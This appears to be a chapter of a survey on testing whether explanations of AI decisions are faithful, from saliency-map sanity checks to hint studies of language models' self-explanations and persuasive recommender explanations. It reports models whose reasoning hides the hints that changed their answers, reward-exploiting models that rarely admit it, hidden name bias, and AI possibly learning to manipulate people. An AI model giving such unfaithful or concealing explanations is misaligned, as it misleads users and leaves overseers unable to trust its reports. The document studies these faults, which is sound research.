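Some explanations do not depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tested explanation methods on networks that classify images. A network's weights are the numbers that hold everything it learned in training. They replaced these with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and reran each method on the same pictures. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if a method still produces the same heat map of the bird, the map describes the photograph rather than the network.

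The plain gradient and a related method called GradCAM passed the test. The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps however the researchers changed the weights. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any trained model.

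With other methods, the scores changed in ways that the eye would have missed. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the bird's outline stayed visible after several rounds of scrambling. But the plus and minus signs of the scores became random almost as soon as the scrambling began, and the correlation that accounts for signs fell to zero.

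In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method's explanations stayed the same when a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, those explanations could never have explained anything about the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

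Developers still use the weight test on new methods. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that randomising part of a bird classifier cut its accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%, and that the rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1.00 to zero. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three layers of an image network left the correlation at about 1.00 for a method called SplitLRP.

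Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the scrambling test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided backpropagation fails that test, but it clearly beat several gradient methods on a deletion test in which they covered parts of each picture with a blurred copy. They gave two explanations for the conflict. First, gradient maps are noisy, and pure noise does very well on the scrambling test because two unrelated patterns of noise have nothing in common. Second, scrambling from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling the layers above them can't make the lake matter, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after.

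The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained to attend to different objects. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

Binder and colleagues object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change when the model's weights are scrambled, and the objection seems right. They don't dispute that a good explanation should depend on the weights. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. The small change in SplitLRP's maps is partly excusable, since much of the network was left unscrambled. Still, maps that barely change when the last three layers are scrambled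 can't help an engineer who wants to know what those layers learned.

### Planting a known reason

Testers can use deletion and scrambling when they don't know the model's actual reasons for a decision. They can also build a model that has to use a particular reason, so that they know it in advance, and then check whether the explanation identifies it.

Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of easily confused bird species. They first reassigned the two labels at random, with equal probability, so that nothing about the bird could predict its label. They then altered the pictures with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that scored well above 50% had to be using the alteration. Because it could also classify a picture by the absence of a watermark, they counted the place where the watermark would have been as part of the correct explanation.

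Of the 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. At that accuracy, a faithful attribution should put nearly all of its score on the altered region. None of the five methods did so consistently. The best, SHAP, put 69% of its score there on average, in pictures where the region covered about 40% of the area and random scores would therefore have put about 40% there.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, went further and set some of the networks' weights by hand, so they knew exactly what each one computed. Every attribution method did well on a simple weighted sum. Several struggled when one input cancelled another, as when a hospital's model should stop treating a normal temperature as a sign of health because the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In the handmade network, the gradient at such a point is zero, so gradient methods give both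 inputs a score of zero. Their average error was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, by trying many combinations of inputs.

The exercise also revealed a software fault. A method called DeepLIFT should have ignored inputs that had no effect on the answer, but it gave them large scores, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a widely used programming library that applied one step of the calculation in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero once they corrected it.

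For language models, they trained a small version of Llama to give one fixed reply whenever a certain trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured how much of each method's score fell on that word. In a version of the model that obeyed the trigger very reliably, the results were far apart:

| Method | Share of the score on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 100% |
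| Shapley value sampling | 67% |
| LIME | 37% |
| KernelSHAP (estimates SHAP scores by fitting a weighted sum) | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | 4% |

The perfect score needs some caution, since removing words one at a time works best when a single word switches the whole reply. In a version that responded to the trigger less reliably, the methods ranked in the same order, but each put less than 8% of its score on the trigger.

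A faithful explanation can get a low score if the model uses parts of the input that the test assumes it ignores. When Lee and colleagues trained networks to name shapes on backgrounds that carried no information, about 95% of the attribution fell inside the shape for one type of network and about 70% for another. They suspect that the second type did use the background somewhat. Reassigning the labels, as Zhou and colleagues did, or setting the weights by hand makes such unexpected use much less likely.

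Tests with planted reasons are usually criticised for using toy models. *AttributionLab* (2023), another project of this kind, concedes that such settings may look primitive but defends them as a laboratory for examining methods before deployment. That is a good defence of using them to reject methods. If a method misses a trigger word that controls the entire reply, a lender has little reason to trust it with a hundred interacting inputs. But a method that finds the trigger may still fail on the loan model. And where Lee and colleagues scored the exact size of an attribution, they calculated the correct size by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so their scores depend on the choice that Picard and colleagues showed to be so influential.

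### Having people predict the model

People can help test faithfulness by predicting what the model will do instead of judging whether its reasons sound good. Their predictions are then checked against the model's actual output. Weller lists this among the tests of understanding that other researchers had proposed. It applies the predictive definition of faithfulness, and what it measures is usually called simulatability.

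A lender could show two groups of volunteers an applicant's details and the model's decision, and give only one group the explanation. Both groups would then predict the model's decisions on new applicants. If the group without the explanation got 60% right and the group with it got 80%, the explanation would have added 20 percentage points. The applicants have to be new because an explanation that begins "We refused you because" gives away the decision it explains. They also have to be varied enough that a volunteer who confuses two linked inputs, such as income and home ownership, makes mistakes.

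A low gain is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. The explanation may be accurate but too long to follow, or the model may behave as most people expect, so volunteers can predict it well without help. A high gain on well-chosen cases is better evidence that the explanation tracks the model's outputs, though not necessarily how the model reaches them.

Weller adds a stricter variation in which the person who received the explanation passes it on to a newcomer, who then takes the test. It is based on the saying that you don't understand something unless you can explain it to a six-year-old.

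### When the methods and the tests disagree

Different attribution methods usually give different answers about the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they put the inputs in the same order. According to the paper, disagreement is to be expected because many of the methods compute different quantities, so it need not mean that most of them are wrong. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same replacement values before interpreting a difference between them.

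The tests themselves also conflict, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues can illustrate. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A past missed payment adds 3 points and a run of recent credit checks adds 2.5, for a total of 9.5. The refusal letter has room for two reasons.

A Shapley method splits the joint effect of the short history and the heavy use, giving each 2 points, so the letter names the missed payment and the credit checks. Neutralising the two named factors removes 5.5 points, whereas neutralising the missed payment and the short history would remove 7, so a letter naming those two would score better on comprehensiveness. The original letter scores better on sufficiency, because keeping only the factors it names preserves 5.5 of the 9.5 points, while keeping only the missed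 payment and the short history preserves 3.

The choice could matter to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the lender had misrecorded her use of credit, correcting the error would take 4 points off her score, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter. But nothing in the letter would prompt her to check that record.

Shanklin and colleagues sorted eight published measures into three groups. The first group tests whether the scores predict how much the output will change, the second whether the output depends on the named inputs, and the third whether those inputs are enough to support the output. They conclude that a tester should choose the measure that fits what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation.

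For American refusal letters, this partly settles what should replace a neutralised input. The letter explains why the applicant was refused when others were approved, so the tester should substitute the values of someone who only just qualified. Wells Fargo researchers proposed a procedure for generating such letters that allows this choice, but they illustrated it with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input, which is much stronger than an applicant needs to get a loan. How to treat joint effects remains open, because dividing them among the inputs avoids double counting but can hide the most useful correction.

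### Who can run the tests

Most of these tests need access that only the explainer has. To measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a tester has to submit altered inputs and see the model's probabilities. She doesn't need the weights, so a lender could let outsiders query its model while keeping the model secret. But if the lender returned only approvals and refusals, much of the information would be lost. With a cut-off at 0.50, a change that lowered the predicted probability of refusal from 0.90 to 0.51 would look the same as one that did nothing.

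The scrambling test requires the model's weights, and the version with shuffled labels requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. Both also require running the explanation software on the altered model, and a company may guard that software as closely as the model.

Anyone can build a known reason into their own model and check whether a published explanation method finds it, and Lee and colleagues have released their tools for doing this. This tests the method in general, but it can't show whether a particular lender applied the method correctly or changed the result before putting it in a letter.

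Simulation requires only volunteers and many of the model's decisions on varied cases, so it can be done without examining the model's internals. The explainer already has these decisions, but outsiders must collect them, for instance by submitting made-up profiles. A refused applicant has only one application, one decision and one letter, which isn't enough for any of the tests.

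## Testing the explanations that language models give of their own answers

Anyone who can question a language model can also ask why it gave its answer, and the model will usually reply with a fluent paragraph. This self-explanation takes almost no effort to get, requires no access to the model's weights and is written in ordinary words. A refused applicant could even ask follow-up questions about it. But she can learn about the decision from it only if it describes what produced the answer.

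The way a language model works doesn't guarantee that its explanation of an answer describes how it produced that answer. The model writes a small piece of text at a time, calculating probabilities for each piece from everything written so far. If a user asks why it advised refusing a loan, the model runs the same kind of calculation on the conversation, which now includes the refusal, and writes a likely continuation. Its training text contains many reasons that people give for refusing loans, so it could write a sensible one even if another program had made the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has no access to the process behind its own answers. That may be too strong, because the model can draw on its internal results for the earlier text as well as the words. Experiments are needed to find out whether its explanations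 use those results.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that an answer can depend on this reasoning even if the reasoning misdescribes what drove the decision. For example, if a hint in the prompt favours option B, a model may write an argument for B that doesn't mention the hint, then choose B because of that argument.

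*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. Many experiments look for only one of these faults, which partly explains why their results appear to disagree.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an early demonstration that models' explanations can be incomplete. They added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as a pattern in the positions of the example answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

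In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

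Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option for a given question. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen this option in a previous conversation. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. A separate language model judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

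The reasoning acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as the professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. The number of parameters a model used for each calculation was almost unrelated to its score.

These percentages also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to the model may explain the difference. Under a second procedure, which searched for keywords before using any judge, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A keyword search can count a passing mention of the professor's opinion as an acknowledgment, even if the model doesn't admit that the opinion determined its answer.

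People who see only the final reply learn much less about the hint than those who also see the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the reply about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which used the same data, found that in 55.4% of influenced cases the reasoning acknowledged the hint and the reply did not. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. But the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have left out the hint simply because they left out the reasoning.

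Hint tests have become less informative as models have improved, because models that ignore the hints give testers nothing to examine. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) instead looked for influences that nobody had planted. It gave models hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and searched for details that shifted the outcome without appearing in the reasoning. In hiring, it found such a bias linked to Black-sounding names in five models. The shifts it measured were only 3–5%, too small to notice in any single decision but enough to change the result for some applicants near the borderline.

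### Adding a word and checking the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues introduced a more general test in 2023. A tester adds a word to the input, runs the model again, and checks whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation cites the word. Siegel and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-72B. The input described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to classify whether this implied that the man was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability to the option that the text didn't settle this. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to the option that he was outdoors. Its explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, didn't mention "greyish".

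For each insertion, influence is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Mention is 1 if the explanation cites the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions and gets these results:

| | Explanation cites the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

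The hit rate is the share of influential words that the explanations cite, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless words that they cite, here 20 out of 80, or 25%. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between influence and mention. It multiplies the two counts where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two counts where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

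φ = (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42

Phi would be 1 if the explanations cited exactly the words that mattered, and 0 if citing a word had no connection with its influence.

Atanasova and colleagues' original test looked only at the influential words, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire input as its explanation. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 100%, and a reader would learn nothing about which words mattered. The numerator of phi would be 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0. The denominator would also be zero, so phi is strictly undefined, but it is natural to count this as no correlation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced the correlational version of the test, stresses that a useful explanation must also leave out what had no effect.

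A weakness of phi is that it falls when influential words are rare, even if the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. If only 20 insertions in 1,000 changed the answer, the same hit rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 25% would give a phi of just 0.16. In one of the datasets that Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer, so short explanations scored better mainly because they cited fewer words that hadn't changed the answer. As an alternative, the researchers prompt a model for explanations of several lengths and combine the resulting hit and false-alarm rates into a score from 0.5, for no information, to 1.

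They tested 75 models, and larger models within a family generally scored higher. They caution that the tasks required only common sense, so an accurate model's real reasons would probably also convince people. The test could therefore overestimate how faithful explanations are when a model's real reasons are unconvincing.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested for unsound explanations instead. Language models often say that they ruled out an option because its description lacked a fact. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, said it ruled out a film because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its answer, so the stated reason had some effect on the model's choice for this item.

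The results over many items were mixed. In one set of runs with three small models, Rastogi counted the items where only one of the two sentences moved the choice. The missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. Three other models showed no reliable difference. The clearest effect came from where a sentence was added, regardless of its content. An irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was added to the rejected option than when it was added to one the model hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile did contain the fact that the model called missing.

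### Predicting the model from its explanation

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which used other language models as observers in a simulation test. A model first reads a case, such as the profile of a possible heart patient, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. An observer then sees a similar profile and predicts the model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers took the similar profiles, which differed from the original in at most two features, from real datasets rather than creating them by inserting random words.

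Observers who already predict well have little room to improve, so the paper reports the improvement as a share of what was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or a 30% reduction in errors.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised prediction accuracy, averaged over five observers, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar test in which people as well as language models made the predictions, and its results were also positive, according to *A Positive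 Case for Faithfulness*.

An explanation might help simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer, whoever writes it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, which suggests that these explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks. This is evidence against the view that models have no access to their own processes. But the advantage is small, since explanations from a model that had played no part in the decision provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

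The paper calls between 5% and 15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The explanation had not mentioned the pedestrians' sex, which evidently mattered more than the principle.

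The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. In income predictions, explanations were especially likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, but no more likely than usual when race or sex changed. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggled to describe how they used relevant features, and that hidden social bias was not the main problem.

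All of these cases were short profiles with a fixed list of features, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour in longer, more natural conversations. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two quantities "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the maximum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. An explanation would have to mention the misleading names to be much use to a programmer.

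In one study, researchers gave a strong language model the transcript of each case and asked it whether a given edit would change the target model's behaviour. Three tools that read the target model's internal activity did not improve the strong model's predictions. In reasoning models, the researchers also found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning.

### Training models to cite what mattered

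Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the insertion test into a training method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If "secretly" is inserted before "stays late", the model may instead answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of that answer should cite "secretly".

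The reward follows directly from the definitions of influence and mention:

reward = 1 if influence = mention, and 0 otherwise

The model earned a reward of 1 for citing an inserted word that changed its answer or for leaving out one that didn't. Cheah and colleagues balanced the training examples so that half of the insertions had changed the answer. A model that always or never cited the inserted word would therefore earn only 0.5 on average. The model wrote 16 explanations for each example, and the training made it more likely to produce explanations like those that earned more than the rest. The researchers used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

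The researchers first tried simpler training, in which the models answered yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For inserted words, the correlation between Llama's replies and the correct ones rose from about zero to 0.537. But when asked to explain their answers, these models often gave generic accounts that left out the influence they had learned to detect.

Training with the reward improved the explanations. Phi for inserted words reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The researchers also trained models on added opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The highest phi they report is 0.664 on the kinds of task used in training and 0.691 on unfamiliar ones. The explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't cite the insertion, and the models did not start copying out the prompt, which would have ensured that the inserted word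 appeared.

The skill carried over poorly from one kind of influence to another. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on added opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the answer, and they did not update these records. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old records instead of from better explanations.

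Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting influences and describing them. Their models learned to predict whether a proposed edit would change their own behaviour, and this ability carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training the models to write open explanations gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also cite an earlier method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

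### Scores and edits that fail the test

Self-explanations look weaker when a model has to give exact scores instead of a paragraph. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested this on entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as two shops' listings for a camera. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B to make the decision, score the importance of each field or word, and edit the records to reverse the decision.

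The scores depended heavily on how the models were asked for them. When the request was reworded, the rank correlation between the original and new scores was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The score for a whole field was often only weakly related to the scores for the words in it. The models' edits could also contradict their scores. With the simplest prompt, Llama had assigned on average only 6% of the total importance to the fields it changed to reverse its decision, compared with 73% for ChatGPT-5.

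Post-hoc methods gave considerably more trustworthy explanations in the same tests, but they had to query the model many times for each decision. Teofili and colleagues therefore had a post-hoc method check only the features that the self-explanations named most often. This gave explanations of similar quality, in the best case with about a tenth of the computation, so self-explanations can help narrow the search even when they are unreliable.

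Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, gave ten models a similar editing task. Each model classified a text, made a small edit that was supposed to reverse its answer, and then classified the edited version. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%, compared with 12% and 87% for the smallest and largest Qwen models. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

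A model's high success rate at editing reviews to reverse its own answers is only modest evidence of self-knowledge. Changing "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable" would reverse the answer of almost any program that classifies reviews, so a model can succeed by relying on general patterns in reviews. Failure is stronger evidence against self-knowledge, because a model that can't reverse its own answer has misidentified what the answer depended on.

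The experiment also showed that an explanation can become more plausible while becoming less faithful. In one version, the models had to list the words responsible for their answer before editing them. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the share of edits to film reviews that fell on passages people had marked as evidence rose from 43% to 60%, but the model's success rate at reversing its own answer fell from 92% to 82%.

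*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) asked a model to classify points in 20 small datasets and to state the rule it was using. The stated rule sometimes fitted the predictions, but there were also substantial mismatches between the rule, the predictions and the data.

### Are these tests suitable?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so if its answer changes after the text is edited, the change may be due to chance. Trivial details, such as a missing comma, may also change the answer. The model may also ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, so that deleting the stated reasons changes nothing. And it may refuse to answer if the edited text is too unnatural.

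Better experiments can deal with much of this. Karvonen and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times before deciding that an edit had changed the behaviour, and Rastogi used irrelevant sentences to measure the effect of adding any text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated how much randomness limited the observers. Someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, while the model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

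It is harder to dismiss sensitivity to wording as a problem with the insertion test. Even if "greyish" changed Qwen's answer by accident, and no sensible sentence could explain why, the explanation Qwen gave would still mislead, because a reader who believed that the sweeping settled the matter would not expect the colour of a building to change the answer. Similarly, if a model ignores the text, an explanation that cites the text is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

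Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act on them. A doctor might ask a model for arguments for and against several diagnoses and weigh them herself, without assuming that the arguments report how the model works. This is a reasonable use, but people still need to test faithfulness when they want to know why a model decided as it did. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

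### Right on average, wrong about the cause

An explanation can help observers predict a model's decisions in general but omit what decided a particular case. Suppose a lender's model decides on 100 applicants, and income and debts determine the result for 95 of them. The other five are close to the cut-off, and their names change the result. The model's explanations always cite only income and debts. An observer who predicts 70 of the decisions correctly without the explanations might predict 88 with them, a normalised gain of 60%. But the explanations would be incomplete for all five applicants whose names changed the result, and an insertion test that changed only names would show a hit rate of zero.

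The experiments differ in much the same way. Hint studies count only the cases where a planted cue changed the answer, so they concentrate on influences that a model may not report. The predictive test uses similar cases that differ in ordinary ways, and any sensible explanation would mention most of the relevant features. The entity-resolution study requires numerical scores, which demand much more precision than a paragraph that helps someone guess the next answer.

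The findings on model size also conflict less than they seem to. Siegel et al. and Kalyvas et al. compared models of widely varying sizes, including very small ones, and found that larger models did better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the same among the Qwen models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. Its researchers suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that greater size stops helping once a model is modestly capable.

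Someone questioning a single decision can't tell from an average gain of 30% whether her explanation is misleading. A lender with access to the model could check by changing the suspected fact, running the application several times and seeing whether the decision changes. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, at one or two dollars.

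## What makes an explanation persuasive, and what persuasion does to decisions

A shop can test whether an explanation increases sales without knowing whether it is faithful, by showing it to some customers but not others and comparing how often each group buys. This measures what research on recommender systems calls persuasiveness. An effective explanation helps people judge correctly how much they will like the item. A good reason to watch a good film is both persuasive and effective, but an effective explanation of an item someone won't like should discourage them from choosing it.

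Effectiveness takes longer to measure. Each person has to rate an item twice, first from the explanation alone and again after trying it. The difference between the two averages shows whether the explanation makes items look better than they turn out to be. The correlation between the two sets of ratings shows whether it helps people tell the items they will like from the ones they won't. Suppose a viewer rates four films out of 5, using three styles of explanation:

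| | Opinion after watching | Expected from style A | Expected from style B | Expected from style C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Film 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Film 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Film 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with later opinion | | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Style A is the most persuasive. If the viewer watches every film she expects to rate 4 or higher, style A leads her to watch all four and regret two. With style B she watches only the two she likes. With style C her expected ratings are right on average, but she watches one film she likes and one she doesn't, so an unbiased explanation can still be useless for choosing.

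### Twenty-one explanations of one film

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on persuasiveness. The researchers used MovieLens, a film recommender run by a university research group. It relied on user-based collaborative filtering, which draws on the ratings of people with similar tastes, called the user's "neighbours". The researchers showed 78 users 21 explanations for the same film recommendation, with the film's title hidden. After each explanation, the user rated from 1 to 7 how likely she was to go and see the film.

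A bar chart that grouped the neighbours' ratings into good, middling and bad scored highest, at 5.25, against a baseline of about 4.5 for a recommendation with no supporting information. A bar chart with a separate bar for each rating scored 5.09. Extra detail did not necessarily help, as a more complex graph that also showed how closely each neighbour resembled the user scored 4.36, slightly below the baseline. The film's average rating among all users came last, at 3.94.

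The second-highest score, 5.19, was for the statement that MovieLens had been correct for the user 80% of the time in the past. This was the only one of the 21 explanations not based on actual data, and it contained no information about the film. The invented track record persuaded people about as well as the real ratings of people with similar tastes.

These scores record what people said they would do about a film they couldn't identify. In a second study, Herlocker and colleagues tested whether explanations improved the choices of MovieLens users and found no significant gain. The explanations may still have helped, since a study can easily miss a small improvement, but the results don't show that the most persuasive explanations were also the most effective.

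### What readers thought of the books

In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested explanations from a program that recommended books. Between them, 34 people rated 53 recommendations. They first rated each book out of 5 from the explanation alone, with the title and author hidden, then read about the book on Amazon and rated it again.

One explanation was the histogram of neighbours' ratings that had done best on MovieLens. People who saw it overrated the books by an average of 0.74 points. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.02 with their later opinions, so the histogram gave them essentially no help in predicting which books they would like. The program recommends books that similar readers liked, so the histogram looks favourable for almost all of them.

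Another explanation listed keywords from the book's description that matched books the participant had liked. Ratings based on this explanation showed no average bias and had a correlation of 0.34 with the later ratings. The keywords promoted the books less, but they gave readers some idea of which books they would like.

The experiment is small, with only 53 recommendations. If they are treated as independent, a measured correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6, and one of −0.02 with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.25. These ranges overlap, so the advantage of keywords in sorting good matches from bad is less certain than it looks from the two correlations alone. The "later opinion" was also based on the book's Amazon page, since nobody had time to read 53 books. Keywords from one description of a book could be expected to predict people's reactions to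 another description of it, even if neither predicted how much they would enjoy reading it. The overrating is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a sales page is unlikely to make a book look worse than it is.

### Persuading, misleading, deceiving and manipulating

The histogram misled readers without containing a false number, and Bilgic and Mooney were not trying to sell them anything. "Persuasive" and "misleading" therefore need separate definitions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) describe persuasion as intentional influence, without coercion, through symbols, usually words. Persuasion can leave people with true or false beliefs. An explanation misleads if it leaves its reader with a false belief, whatever the explainer intended. If the explainer meant to produce that belief, the explainer is also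 deceiving the reader. A shop that displayed the histogram in good faith would still mislead its customers, and it would be deceiving them if it chose the histogram because customers overrate books after seeing it.

Manipulation is harder to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, but disagree about what else counts. One influential account defines it as hidden influence. That covers subliminal advertising, but not nagging or guilt trips, which people call manipulative even though they usually notice them. Philosophers also dispute whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by citing an operation's 90% survival rate, rather than its 10% fatality rate, to get the patient to agree to it. Both figures are true and mean the same thing, but patients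 are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the first.

With software, it may also be unclear who is manipulating whom. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that proposed definitions draw on the concepts of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It concludes that nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. A definition that requires human intent would miss such cases.

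*Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) defends an "indifference view", on which people manipulate when they choose a means of influence because it works, and not in order to show the other person reasons. For example, the company behind the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge creditworthiness, might describe its formula to help borrowers understand how to improve their scores. If it instead picked whatever description made borrowers think well of the score, it would be manipulating them, even if the description was accurate.

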